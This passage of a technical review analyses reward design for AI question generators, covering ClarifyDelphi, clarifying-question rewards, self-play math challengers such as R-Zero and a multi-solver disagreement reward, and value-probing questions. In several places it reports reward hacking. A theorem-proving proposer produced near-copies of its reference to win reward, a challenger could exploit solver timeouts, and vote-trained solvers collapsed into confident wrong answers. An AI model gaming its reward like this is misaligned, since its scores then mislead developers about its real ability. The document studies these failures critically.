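Performance improved with more human data until the generator had learned from about 5,000 situations, and hardly changed after that. A generator that started from reading-comprehension questions instead of this data wrote the least informative questions. People had written the reading-comprehension questions to be answerable from a passage, but a clarifying question is useless if the description already answers it.

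### What people thought of the questions

The researchers compared the trained generator with five other systems on 500 test situations. One was the same generator without reinforcement learning, and another always asked a "why" question. A third used a classifier to pick the question that seemed most relevant. The last two wrote questions with 14 different openings and picked the one with the highest JSD, the same score used as the reward in training. Only one of them used the entailment filter.

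Crowdworkers first removed questions that were irrelevant or asked for information already in the situation. This left at least 448 of the 500 questions from each system. Workers then judged each situation as generally ok or not ok, and said whether they could think of an answer to the question that would flip their judgement, and whether they could think of one that would make them more certain. A question counted as defeasible if they could think of both. The table shows their ratings beside the scores computed from Delphi.

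| System | Defeasible | Weakener found | Strengthener found | Average JSD | Verdict flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClarifyDelphi | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.191 | 25% |
| Always "why" | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.159 | 22% |
| JSD ranking, filtered | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.259 | 33% |
| No reinforcement learning | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.144 | 21% |
| Relevance classifier | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.138 | 21% |
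| JSD ranking, unfiltered | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.53 | – | – |

Training on the reward raised defeasibility from 0.34 to 0.44. With about 500 questions per system, sampling error is unlikely to explain a gap of roughly 0.06 or more. The gain over the untrained generator is well above that threshold, and the lead over always asking "why" is just above it. The differences among the middle four systems are too small to interpret.

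More than half of the trained generator's questions still failed the test, mostly because workers couldn't think of an answer that would flip their judgement. Some of its questions were poor. For "being careful when opening your car door in a parking lot", it asked, "Are you aware of what is inside your car?" For "Paying more when you are able to because you make more", it asked, "What are you making?"

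The system can also ask follow-up questions. For "stealing money from your parents", it asked how the user had stolen the money. After the answer "from their wallet", it asked how much. The researchers limited these exchanges to three turns because after that the fused sentences got worse and the questions became repetitive.

### Why the highest scores did not go with the best questions

Filtered ranking had a higher average JSD than the trained generator and flipped more of Delphi's verdicts, but people found its questions less defeasible. Pyatkin and colleagues take this as a sign that Delphi's probabilities are not always well calibrated, and warn that relying too much on a model's output may propagate its errors.

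The ranking method probably explains much of the result. For every test situation, the program computed the JSD of 14 questions and kept the highest, and the reported average JSD includes only these top scores. If the scores contain random errors, the top score will tend to be one that a large error has raised. For example, if all 14 questions had a true JSD of 0.15 and the errors had a standard deviation of 0.06, the highest score would average about 0.25, even though the selected question was no better than the rest. The 33% figure for verdict flips is not independent evidence, since it comes from the same invented answers and the same judge.

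The trained generator wrote its test questions without seeing their scores. It couldn't benefit from a chance error on a particular question, so its JSD of 0.191 is a fairer estimate. It could still have learned to exploit errors that recur across many situations, such as a tendency for Delphi to react strongly to certain words.

Among the four systems that did not select test questions by JSD, human ratings of defeasibility rise with the average JSD. The JSD averages are 0.138, 0.144, 0.159 and 0.191, and the corresponding ratings are 0.33, 0.34, 0.37 and 0.44. Four averages are weak evidence, but they are consistent with the view that the JSD partly predicts what people find defeasible, and that picking the question with the highest JSD weakens this relationship. Correlating the JSD with the ratings of individual questions would be a much stronger test. The entailment filter also seems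 to have helped, since ranking without it scored 0.30.

The comparison of training with ranking was not clean because the ranking systems used a different version of the generator. That version had to begin each question with a given word, and some of those words may not have suited the situation. Ranking samples from the generator *before* reinforcement learning would give a cleaner comparison.

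The human test also counts fewer kinds of change than the reward does. Delphi distinguishes "ok" from "good", so a question can earn a reward by moving the verdict between them, but the workers had only one boundary between verdicts. The workers also had to think of the answers themselves, so a question could score zero because nobody thought of the surprising answer that the answer model had found.

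A judge's verdict can also change with the wording of a question. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, rewrote 2,939 dilemmas from an online advice forum, keeping the moral conflict the same, and gave them to four models much larger than Delphi. Small edits, such as removing a sentence or changing the weather, flipped 7.5% of verdicts, about the same rate at which the models contradicted themselves on unchanged text. Rewriting the story from a different point of view flipped 24.3%.

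ClarifyDelphi's fusion step also rewrites the description, so part of its JSD may come from the change in phrasing. The two rates of flipping aren't directly comparable, because the forum dilemmas were at least 1,000 characters long and ClarifyDelphi's situations are short phrases. A designer could estimate the effect of phrasing by fusing two paraphrases of the same answer into the situation and measuring the JSD between the resulting verdicts.

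### A judge trained on human ratings

In *What Makes it Ok to Set a Fire?*, a follow-up to ClarifyDelphi with several of the same authors, Rao, Jiang and colleagues (2023) trained a model to write the judgement-changing context directly, without the questions or the JSD. For "setting a fire", it might write "at a BBQ" to make the act more acceptable or "to get revenge" to make it less so. They describe the contexts that ClarifyDelphi elicits as elementary, and wanted a model that could combine several details, such as camping in a field of dry grass.

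They replaced Delphi's reaction with a *critic*, a classifier they trained on human ratings of such contexts. GPT-3 wrote the first contexts, the critic removed the weak ones, and a smaller model learned from the rest. The smaller model then wrote new contexts for the critic to filter, and the cycle repeated. An entailment model removed redundant contexts.

Their results show the same gap between a score used for selection and human judgement. The critic approved 53% of GPT-3's contexts, and people judged 56% valid. For the first smaller model, which was trained on contexts the critic had approved, the critic's figure rose to 68% while the human figure fell to 54%. For the final model, the figures were 86% and 71%. From GPT-3 to the final model, the human figure rose by 15 points, less than half the critic's 33-point rise.

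### Rewarding what a reply reveals

Later work on clarifying questions deals mostly with assistants that receive requests that leave out facts about what the user wants. Designers usually measure the effect of a simulated user's reply instead of comparing two invented answers.

Expected information gain is the natural measure of how much a question's possible answers would change a judgement. *Feedback-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Information Seeking in Goal-Oriented Conversations* (2025) applies it to yes-or-no questions that divide a set of possibilities. When the possibilities are equally likely, the best question splits them in half, as in the number-guessing game. Calculating the gain requires a list of the possibilities.

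*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids the list by using the user's true goal, which is available to the training program. The program measures the probability that a language model assigns to the text of that goal before and after the exchange. The reward is the rise in log-probability, averaged over the goal's tokens. The average reward reached about 0.15 after 200 training steps, which means that a typical exchange made each token of the goal about 16% more likely. Asking nothing earns zero, and a question that only distracts the model can earn a negative reward.

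A helpful simulated user may reveal the goal in response to any question, so the generator could earn high rewards with generic questions. Deng and her colleagues therefore trained with a strict simulator that gave information only in reply to specific, relevant questions. ClarifyDelphi's answer model poses a similar risk, since it is designed to produce one answer on each side.

The trained question generator raised the average success rate of five models on simulated customer-service tasks from 23.6% without questions to 27.3%. The tests used 115 retail tasks and only 50 airline tasks, so the gains for individual models are uncertain.

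They also tried rewarding the generator with a language model's rating of question quality, as *SpeakRL* (2025) does. With one of the five models, this matched information gain on the retail tasks, at 18.3%. On the airline tasks, which the generator had not trained on, it scored 8.0%, against 17.3% for information gain and 14.3% for asking no questions. They tested only their own judge and prompt, so other judges may do better.

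In their design, the generator itself scores the goal, so the scoring changes during training. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) uses a frozen model for a similar calculation, which keeps the reward for a given exchange constant. It adds a bonus for asking at the right time, based on a label for whether the request is ambiguous.

The reward most similar to ClarifyDelphi's is in *InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). After the assistant receives a reply and takes its next action, the program computes the log-probability of that action twice, once given the real reply and once with the placeholder "No information found" in its place. The difference is the reward for the question. Computing it doesn't require knowing the user's goal.

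Kong and colleagues prove that the expected reward equals the mutual information between the reply and the next action if the reward is measured against the assistant's average behaviour over all possible replies. The placeholder substitutes for that average. ClarifyDelphi's JSD also equals the mutual information between the answer and Delphi's verdict if the weakener and the strengthener are equally likely. InfoPO, by contrast, takes replies from a simulated user, so unlikely replies have little effect on the expected reward.

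They also prove that an assistant can't succeed reliably without a minimum amount of this information. To identify the right one of eight equally likely goals 90% of the time, it needs at least 1.56 nats over the conversation. Reaching the minimum doesn't guarantee success, since an assistant can react strongly to a reply and still choose badly. Kong and colleagues therefore combine the information reward with a reward for completing the task. The information reward counts most when every attempt in a group has the same outcome, where GRPO would otherwise learn nothing. They report results 14% to 16% better than those of methods based on GRPO.

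Several designs also check directly that a question isn't redundant. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), which trains a generator to clarify software tasks, a second model tries to answer each question from the existing context and must reply "I don't know" if it can't. This serves the same purpose as ClarifyDelphi's entailment filter, but happens before anyone has answered the question. *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (2025) likewise rewards questions that elicit information the assistant didn't already have.

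### Rewarding what a reply is worth

An answer can tell an assistant something about the user without helping it make a decision. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, give the example of an assistant choosing between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the user prefers can't help with the choice, but asking about an arrival deadline can.

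The two measures can rank questions differently, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the user is equally likely to prefer either of two airlines. The airline question gains 0.693 nats but does not improve the choice of flight. Suppose also that the later flight suits the user with probability 0.8 and the earlier one with probability 0.2. Without asking about arrival, the assistant would choose the later flight and be right 80% of the time. Asking gains only 0.500 nats but raises the success rate to 100%.

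*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) explains how the measures are related. The value of a question is the expected reward from acting after the reply, minus the expected reward from acting now. This difference equals the expected information gain if asking carries no penalty and the assistant's only aim is to reduce its uncertainty, with its reward for acting replaced by the logarithm of the probability it assigns to the true goal.

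ClarifyDelphi's reward falls between the two. The airline question would get no reward, because the reply doesn't change the decision. But any change of verdict is rewarded, even if the new verdict is worse.

Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026) show in *What Am I Missing?* how large that difference can be in mathematics, where a program can check the answers. A model working on a problem stops to ask a question, then continues with the reply. They define the question's effect as the JSD between the model's answers before and after, and note that this measures the size of the change but not whether accuracy improves. In the 168 cases where the model had been wrong and inconsistent across repeated attempts, its answer changed in 136, but accuracy rose by only 5.6 percentage points. In the 135 cases where it had been right every time, accuracy fell by 13.8 points. Over all 539 cases, accuracy rose by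 0.22 points.

In most of these experiments, the same model asked and answered the questions, so the replies contained no outside information. A real user's reply does, and would probably help more often. Still, many of the changes were from one wrong answer to another, and a reward for the size of the change would have favoured them.

To reward improvement directly, Huang and colleagues run the task several times from the same point in a conversation, with the same hidden user goal. In some runs the assistant first asks the question being tested, and in the others it continues as usual. The question's value is the difference between the two average task scores. If the assistant succeeds in 70% of the runs with the question and 50% of the others, its value is 0.2. This value can shrink during training as the assistant gets better at doing the task without the reply, so they keep measuring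 it.

Their assistant had the best average score in all ten of their test settings. They also compared value with information gain more directly by changing only the rule for choosing which questions to try during training. Guidance by an approximate measure of information gain improved scores over no guidance in four of six settings and lowered them in two, by 3.3 and 2.0 points. Guidance by value did better than both in all six. They suggest that informative questions may have used up turns that the assistant needed for the task.

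Huang and colleagues also report less favourable results for InfoPO than its developers did. It did better than ordinary GRPO in six of the ten settings and worse in four. They developed a rival method, so someone else needs to repeat this comparison.

*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) trains an assistant that can ask a limited number of questions, and rewards it for how much of the user's hidden requirements its final result satisfies. Every attempt in a group can satisfy the requirements that are easy to guess from the request, so subtracting the group's average reward leaves little credit for asking about them. In one version of the training, the simulated user may stop answering at any time, which should encourage the assistant to ask its most valuable questions first.

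These rewards require much more from the training environment than ClarifyDelphi's does. The program must have access to the user's goal, score the finished task and replay a conversation many times. Huang and colleagues, who simulated all their users, acknowledge that this is difficult with real people. A moral situation may have no agreed verdict to score against, in which case a designer can measure whether an answer changes the judgement but not whether the change is an improvement.

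## Questions on which several solvers reach different answers

When several models get different answers to the same mathematics problem, at most one of those answers is right. Researchers have therefore rewarded question generators for writing problems that a group of models answer differently, and then trained a model on those problems. A question is informative here if practising on it makes the model better at mathematics.

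### Training on self-written problems

*Self-play* training usually starts from two copies of one model. One copy, the question generator (also called the *challenger* or *proposer*), writes problems. The other, the *solver*, attempts them and learns from the results. The two take turns training, so the problems should get harder as the solver improves, without people having to write them.

Training the solver still requires a way to check its answers. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one model both writes and solves programming tasks, and a program runs the code to find the correct answer. Most mathematics problems written in words can't be checked that way. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) instead takes a vote among the solver's own answers. Each round of the method has five steps.

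1. The challenger writes a problem, and the solver answers it ten times.
2. The most common answer becomes the *pseudo-label*, which stands in for the correct answer. The program computes p, the share of the ten answers that match it.
3. The challenger's reward is min(p, 1 − p), minus a penalty if the problem resembles others in the same batch. GRPO updates the challenger.
4. The updated challenger writes 8,000 problems. The program keeps those on which three to seven of the ten answers match the pseudo-label.
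5. The solver trains on these problems with GRPO, earning 1 for an answer that matches the pseudo-label and 0 for any other.

The paper writes the reward as 1 − 2|p − ½|, where p is the fraction of answers that match the pseudo-label. This equals twice min(p, 1 − p), and the factor of two affects only the reward's weight relative to other terms, such as the penalty. The reward is highest when half the answers match and falls to zero when all of them do, so it gives the challenger nothing to learn from if the solver is confident about every problem.

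Huang and colleagues justify the peak at one half with a lower bound on how much a solver can learn from a problem. The bound is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of a correct answer. But R-Zero's p measures agreement with the solver's own majority answer, so it is a success rate only when that answer is right. If a solver gives the same wrong answer in all ten attempts, p is 1 and the challenger gets no reward for exposing the mistake.

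Over three rounds, the average score of a 4-billion-parameter model on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.6 to 49.9 (49.1 elsewhere in the paper). Part of this gain did not depend on rewarding the challenger, since a solver trained on problems from an untrained challenger reached 45.0, a third of the full gain. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 48.6 before training, 52.1 with the untrained challenger and 53.7 with the trained one, so two-thirds of its gain did not depend on the reward.

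*Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai et al., 2025) reports a similar result with a simpler reward. The solver answers each problem four times, and the proposer earns 1 if some but not all of the answers agree. Accuracy rose from 79.1% to 94.8% on three-digit multiplication and from 44.0% to 60.0% on linear equations. When the proposer received no updates of its own, accuracy still reached 93.4% and 56.3%, but the two roles shared weights, so the proposer changed as the solver learned. Rewarding the solver only for putting its answer in the right format raised accuracy on linear equations to 55.3%. These are the best test scores at any point in training, so they overstate the performance of every version.

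A solver can improve a good deal by practising on its own problems, whatever the challenger's reward. A test of a new reward therefore has to use a solver that practised without that reward as its baseline, not the untrained solver.

### How often the pseudo-labels are right

Huang and colleagues drew 200 questions from each of the first three rounds and treated GPT-4o's answers as correct. By that standard, the pseudo-labels were right on 79% of questions in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. In an appendix that uses Gemini's answers as the reference instead, accuracy for the same size of model fell more steeply, from 71.0% to 56.2% to 48.8%, and to 42.2% after a fourth round. The share of wrong labels in the third round was therefore 37% or 51%, depending on which model supplied the reference.

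The questions probably got harder. The first-round solver, kept fixed for this test, scored 59.0% on first-round questions and 47.0% on third-round ones. But badly posed questions would also lower the solver's score, and GPT-4o may be less reliable on hard questions too.

The solver's average benchmark score rose from 48.06 after one round to 48.44 after two and 49.07 after three, then fell to 46.52 after four. Wrong labels don't fully explain the drop, because the smallest model tested began to get worse when 70.6% of its labels were right, while the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving slightly at 48.8%. Another possible cause is that training only on its own output makes a model lose diversity and amplify its biases.

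*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a wrong majority can reinforce itself. Once a wrong answer wins the vote, training rewards the solver for giving that answer and not for giving the right one, so the wrong answer wins the next vote by more. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which a small model trained on problems from a hard mathematics competition. Almost all its pseudo-labels were wrong from the start. During training, the share of answers matching the majority rose towards 100% while accuracy fell to zero. Neither experiment used a challenger, but R-Zero's solver learns from the same kind of vote.

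*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, concludes that consensus offers "no independent guarantee of correctness". A second model could offer a partial check if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first.

### A reward for disagreement among three solvers

Selvendran and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Uncertainty*, added such a check to the challenger's reward. They argue that a problem can look easy because it happens to fit one solver's biases, and that a model with different training may expose this. They used three solvers:

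- a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model after one round of R-Zero, sampled at a temperature of 0.7
- the same model with the same weights, at a temperature of 1.0
- Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a smaller model from Meta, at a temperature of 0.7

Each solver answers a problem ten times. The program groups answers that are mathematically equivalent, such as 1/2 and 0.5, and takes each solver's plurality answer. It then computes the vote entropy of the three plurality answers and divides it by ln 3. The result is 0 if all three match, 0.58 if two match and 1 if all three differ. It also pools the thirty answers and computes R-Zero's uncertainty from them, where p is now the share of the most common answer among all thirty. The full reward is

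1.0 × min(p, 1 − p) + 0.5 × (vote entropy ÷ ln 3) − repetition penalty

A problem's penalty is the share of the batch that falls in its cluster of similarly worded problems. Output that the program can't parse earns −1. GRPO updates the challenger, as in R-Zero.

Some hypothetical cases show how the terms combine, leaving out the repetition penalty.

| Answers | Uncertainty | Vote entropy ÷ ln 3 | Reward |
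|---|---|---|---|
| All three solvers always answer A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each solver answers A six times and B four times | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Two solvers always answer A, the third always B | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Each solver always gives a different answer | 0.33 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Each solver gives one answer three times and seven others once, with no overlap | 0.10 | 1 | 0.60 |

When the solvers are close to guessing, the reward can be almost as high as when two confident solvers contradict a third. R-Zero's uncertainty reward falls when answers scatter widely, which gives some protection against problems that are too hard for the solvers. The vote entropy removes much of that protection because it depends only on each solver's most common answer, not on how narrowly that answer won.

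Disagreement seems to be a stronger signal than uncertainty in Selvendran and Zhang's training logs, although they say that weighting uncertainty at 1.0 and disagreement at 0.5 preserves uncertainty "as the primary signal". In the last batch, uncertainty, which can't exceed 0.5, averaged 0.206, while disagreement averaged 0.718, or 0.359 after weighting. GRPO updates depend on differences between questions, and disagreement also varied more, with a weighted standard deviation of 0.139 against 0.083 for uncertainty.

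The uncertainty term also differs from R-Zero's because it pools answers across solvers. If two solvers always answer A and the third always answers B, R-Zero's reward for the first solver alone is zero, but the pooled reward is 0.33 out of a possible 0.5. Pooling therefore already rewards some disagreement between models. An experiment with pooling but without the vote entropy term would show whether that term adds anything.

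### What the rising disagreement score measured

The average disagreement score rose from 0.609 to 0.718 over eight batches of challenger training, while uncertainty stayed near 0.20. The challenger did learn to write questions that score higher on disagreement, but it is less clear what kind of questions these are, because two of the three solvers have identical weights. Those two can both differ from Llama, but when all three answers differ, the same model has given two different answers to one question.

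The final score requires many such splits. Suppose all three solvers answered every question, and let t be the share of questions with a three-way split. If every other question had a two-to-one split, then

t + 0.579 × (1 − t) = 0.718

t = (0.718 − 0.579) / (1 − 0.579) = 0.33

Any unanimous questions would lower the average, so t would have to be higher. At least a third of the questions therefore had a three-way split.

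The standard deviations that Selvendran and Zhang report allow a closer estimate, because the score can take only three values.

| Plurality answers | First batch | Last batch |
|---|---|---|
| All three match | 17% | 7% |
| Two match | 51% | 51% |
| All three differ | 31% | 42% |

The share of two-to-one splits didn't change. Three-way splits replacing unanimous answers can explain the whole rise, and each of these new splits required the Qwen solver to give different answers to the same question.

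If the Qwen solver strongly favoured one answer, that answer would normally win the vote at both temperatures. Its two copies split mostly when no answer has a clear lead, and the winner among ten samples is then largely a matter of chance. Three *identical* solvers that guess evenly among five answers would give three different answers 48% of the time and split two to one in another 48% of cases. Their average score would be 0.48 + 0.48 × 0.58, or 0.76, although their between-model disagreement is zero.

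The uncertainty figures also suggest that the solvers were often unsure. If every solver always gave the same answer to each question, any question they disagreed on would have a pooled uncertainty of 0.33. An average disagreement score of 0.718 means that they disagreed on at least 72% of questions, so uncertainty would have averaged at least 0.24. It averaged 0.206, which is possible only if some solvers gave different answers when they repeated the same question.

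Two-to-one splits are also hard to interpret. Llama is the smaller model and had no R-Zero training, so it may have got wrong a problem that the Qwen solver can already do. A better test would use three models of similar ability from different developers and compute the JSD from the ten answers each solver already provides, because the JSD subtracts within-model uncertainty.

These estimates assume that every solver responds within the 30-second limit. If one doesn't, the program appears to divide by the logarithm of the number that did. Two different answers from two solvers would then score 1, whereas a two-to-one split among three solvers scores 0.58. The challenger could therefore raise its reward by writing problems that one solver can't finish in time.

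Selvendran and Zhang also observe that the repetition penalty averaged only 0.001 to 0.004, and infer that rewarding disagreement promotes diversity by itself. But the penalty detects only shared wording within one batch. *R-Diverse* (2026) calls this a weakness of R-Zero, since a challenger can return to old problem types in later batches or reuse the same reasoning in new words. Diversity seems to matter, since the solver's average fell from 49.07 to 45.76 when Huang and colleagues removed the penalty from R-Zero.

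### Whether the solver learned more

Selvendran and Zhang trained the challenger on the new reward, then trained a solver on the challenger's problems and compared it with a solver from one round of R-Zero.

| Benchmark | Before self-play | R-Zero, one round | With disagreement reward | Difference from R-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 43.51 | 59.20 | 60.40 | +1.20 |
| AMC | 36.80 | 44.38 | 45.70 | +1.32 |
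| Olympiad | 19.93 | 29.48 | 30.96 | +1.48 |
| Competition average | 33.41 | 44.35 | 45.69 | +1.34 |
| GSM8K | 78.32 | 89.99 | 89.39 | −0.60 |

The researchers attribute the loss on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, to a smaller training set with fewer routine problems, but they did not test this. The average gain across all four benchmarks is 0.85 points.

The comparison is unequal because the disagreement version had one more round of challenger training, followed by more solver training. An ordinary second round might also have helped. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, a second round added 0.38 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.85 for the larger one. Those averages cover more benchmarks and use a different grading method, so they can't be subtracted directly from 1.34. The right control would be a second round of R-Zero from the same solver, with the original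 reward and the same number of problems.

Chance could also account for much of the gain. On MATH-500, 1.20 points is six of the 500 problems. Selvendran and Zhang give one score for each system and no spread across repeated runs. In a related experiment with a larger model, described in the next part, average mathematics scores had standard deviations of 1.1 and 2.9 points across repeated runs. So the evidence that this reward improves the solver is weak, though scores also rose on all three competition benchmarks.

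The solver may also fail to learn from questions that expose its confident mistakes, although exposing them is the strongest argument for a second model. Suppose the Qwen solver always answers 12, Llama always answers 15, and 15 is correct. The challenger earns a high reward. But Selvendran and Zhang present their reward as a drop-in replacement that leaves the rest of R-Zero unchanged, so the filter would presumably discard the problem. It keeps only problems with three to seven matching answers, and this one has ten. If the filter let it through, the solver's own vote would make 12 the pseudo-label, and the solver would earn full reward for the wrong answer.

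The problems that do pass are those with close votes, and a close vote is more likely to pick a wrong answer. If each question has one correct answer, at most one of the three solvers' plurality answers is right when all three differ, and at most two are right when two solvers agree. Given the logged shares above, no more than 62% of plurality answers in the first batch could have been correct, and no more than 55% in the last. These limits apply to the average across the three solvers, so Qwen alone may have done better. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* likewise finds that the share of questions with a wrong majority answer rises sharply with difficulty. Selvendran and Zhang did not measure the accuracy of their labels. Doing so would have helped show whether the new reward makes the labels worse.

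### Rewards based on correctness and on learning

*Learning What to Practice* (2026) adopts both R-Zero's uncertainty formula and its repetition penalty. Other designs also favor problems of medium difficulty but check answers against something other than the solver's vote, so p is a real success rate.

Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Socratic-Zero*, used a fixed model with 235 billion parameters to judge each answer. They valued a problem at 1 if the solver succeeded half the time, 0.61 if it succeeded 30% of the time, and 0.14 if it succeeded 10% of the time. Their 8-billion-parameter solver averaged 56.1% on seven benchmarks, compared with 40.7% when trained on a fixed set of synthetic problems. The large model also rewrote problems and supplied reference solutions, so much of the gain may come from its knowledge.

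*WIST* (2026) takes its answers from web documents. The challenger writes a question and answer while looking at a document, and the solver has to answer without seeing it. The reward depends on p(1 − p), which also peaks when half the solver's answers are correct. Taking answers from documents avoids the need for a stronger model, but the reference answer may be wrong if the challenger misreads the document.

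Even a true success rate doesn't show whether practicing a problem will help the solver. A solver may succeed half the time on a tedious multiplication and half the time on a problem that requires a new method, and the proposer earns the same reward for both. *CompassPlay* (2026) therefore rewards the proposer for problems that should improve the solver on a chosen target.

It does this by comparing gradients. The gradient of a model's loss on a problem, g, is the direction of change in its parameters that would increase the loss fastest, and a training step moves the other way. Let g_ref be the gradient on a set of reference problems. A small step of size η on the new problem lowers the loss on the reference problems by about

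η × (g · g_ref)

Practising on the new problem helps with the reference problems if the gradients point the same way, and does harm if they point in opposite directions. The reward is the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which ranges from −1 to 1. Because the cosine doesn't depend on the size of the gradients, the proposer can't earn more just by writing problems with large ones. The proposer can earn the reward only for problems that the solver gets right in some attempts but not all.

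The main experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter model on programming tasks, with 32 mathematics problems and their solutions as the reference. It compared this reward with the *Absolute Zero* reward, which is 1 minus the success rate.

| Version | Coding average | Mathematics average |
|---|---|---|
| Before self-play | 46.63 | 40.54 |
| Solver training only | 55.01 | 48.03 |
| Success-rate reward | 56.91 | 47.72 |
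| Gradient reward | 58.41 | 50.37 |

On mathematics, the success-rate reward did no better than giving the proposer no reward, although the no-reward version had only one run. The gradient reward beat the success-rate reward by 1.50 points on coding and 2.65 on mathematics, averaged over three runs of each. The coding gain is more certain because the mathematics scores varied much more between runs. The gradient calculations also take time, and when both methods used 69 GPU-hours, the gains were 0.96 points on coding and 0.67 on mathematics.

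In this comparison, the gradient reward has an advantage in information as well as in design. Its reference problems come from the training half of a dataset whose test half supplies one of the mathematics benchmarks, while the success-rate reward had no such guidance. Using this information is reasonable when a designer knows what the solver should get better at, and it follows the definition of an informative question more closely than disagreement does.

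In a second experiment, on theorem proving, the proposer still found a shortcut. It was given a theorem that the solver had already proved, with that proof as the reference. By the 75th round, 96% of its eligible problems were near-copies of the given theorem. Multiplying the reward by a measure of how much the new problem's wording differed from the original kept near-copies below 0.5% in later rounds.

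A designer could also measure learning directly. SOAR trains a copy of the solver on a group of problems and rewards the proposer for the copy's gain on reference problems. *CompassPlay* reports a reimplementation of SOAR in which 20 steps took 109 GPU-hours, longer than 200 steps of *CompassPlay*'s own method, and left the solver worse than before training. This test was a single run of a rival method, with several changes to the original procedure.

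### Filtering problems before the solver trains on them

Changing the challenger's reward may not be enough to keep self-play stable. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) separated the reward from the *gate*, the rule that decides which problems the solver trains on. The challenger wrote short Python programs, and the solver had to predict what each would print. The gate admitted a program only if it ran without error and printed the same output on two runs.

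The experiments varied whether the solver was rewarded for matching the true output or for agreeing with its own other answers. The proposer's reward was 1 minus the solver's accuracy, and the experiments also varied whether that accuracy was measured against the true output or the one the proposer had claimed. A second version of the task used a small invented language in which every valid expression evaluates to exactly one integer.

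| Gate | Solver's reward | Proposer's reference | Python accuracy | Invented language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | True output | True output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Agreement | True output | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Agreement | Claimed output | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | True output | True output | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | True output | Claimed output | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Agreement | True output | 0.002 | 0.38 |
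| Off | Agreement | Claimed output | 0.007 | 0.18 |

Before training, accuracy was about 0.14 on Python and 0.53 on the invented language. Every version improved with the gate on, even when the solver never learned the true output. Without the gate, every version collapsed on Python, but on the invented language, where no program can have an ambiguous output, only the solvers with the agreement reward collapsed.

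Pu and colleagues attribute the two failures to different causes. Without a gate, the proposer filled the training set with programs whose output varies from run to run, which a solver can't learn to predict even when trained on the true output. A solver rewarded for agreement can also earn the full reward by consistently giving the same answer, right or wrong. Within about 200 steps, its answers agreed almost completely and were almost all wrong.

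Giving the proposer the true outputs made this second collapse faster. Pu and colleagues think the proposer then wrote cleaner programs, on which the solver's answers agreed more easily. Better information for the proposer therefore doesn't compensate for training the solver on votes.

R-Zero has its own filter, which keeps a question only if three to seven answers match, and removing it lowered the average on general reasoning from 31.15 to 26.69. But the filter depends on the same votes as the labels, so it can't detect a mistake that the solver makes often. Selvendran and Zhang's reward applies to the challenger and doesn't fix this weakness. Pu and colleagues' result is a warning about the multi-solver design but not a direct test of it, because they didn't test a disagreement reward or mathematics problems stated in words, where no program can confirm that a question has one answer.

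They also deliberately let some rejected programs through, basing the solver's reward on agreement and the proposer's on claimed outputs. Admitting 5% of the programs that failed the check raised the gap between agreement and accuracy in training from 0.16 to 0.44, while accuracy on held-out programs barely moved, from 0.674 to 0.668. Held-out accuracy was still 0.651 at 20% but only 0.004 at 40%, where the average over a broader mix of tests was 0.329, slightly above its starting value of 0.313. A solver can therefore improve modestly on general benchmarks while failing almost completely on the kind of problem it has been practising. Selvendran and Zhang tested their solver on general benchmarks after a single round with the new reward, and they acknowledge that they have not tested whether the reward prevents collapse over several rounds.

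## Questions written to tell models apart

When models disagree about a mathematics problem, at least one of them is wrong, but their different answers may all be defensible when the question is whether people should be free to work very long hours. Someone choosing between the models may want to know how they differ on such questions, so the goal is to measure the disagreement itself. A question is informative for this purpose if the answers show something lasting about the models, such as how much weight each gives to tradition.

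### Value questions that every model answers alike

Most published questions about values do a poor job of telling models apart. Competing models trained to be harmless will all agree, for example, that fairness should be promoted. Duan, Yi and colleagues (2026) call this the informativeness challenge in *AdAEM*. One of their examples is "Should I think it's important to be ambitious?", which is too general to separate models. Developers may also have trained their models on the older question sets. The AdAEM system therefore looks for questions about specific and recent disputes, such as "Is the anti-war protest in Germany against arms shipments to Ukraine justified?"

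Duan and colleagues describe the answers using the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of ten basic values: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security. Each answering model gives a yes, no or neutral answer with three reasons, and another language model labels the values that each reason reflects. The labels ignore the answer itself, so whether two models count as agreeing depends only on the values their reasons reflect. Two models that both appeal to security, for example, count as agreeing even if one says yes and the other says no.

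### The objective and its relation to the JSD

Let pᵢ be the distribution over values that model i expresses when it answers a question, and let q be the distribution of values in the question's own wording. For K models, AdAEM looks for the question that maximizes

JSD_α(p₁, …, p_K) + (β/K) Σᵢ JSD(q, pᵢ)

The term on the left, which the paper calls informativeness, is a weighted JSD, with a weight αᵢ for each model. With equal weights, it is the JSD for n models given earlier, except that the distributions cover values instead of answers.

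The other term, *disentanglement*, is the average of K two-way divergences, one between the question and each model. It is meant to discourage leading questions. If a question stresses safety, the models may mention safety only because the question did. The weight β sets how much this term counts, and Duan and colleagues used β = 1.

A made-up example with two models and only two values, security and self-direction, shows how the terms combine.

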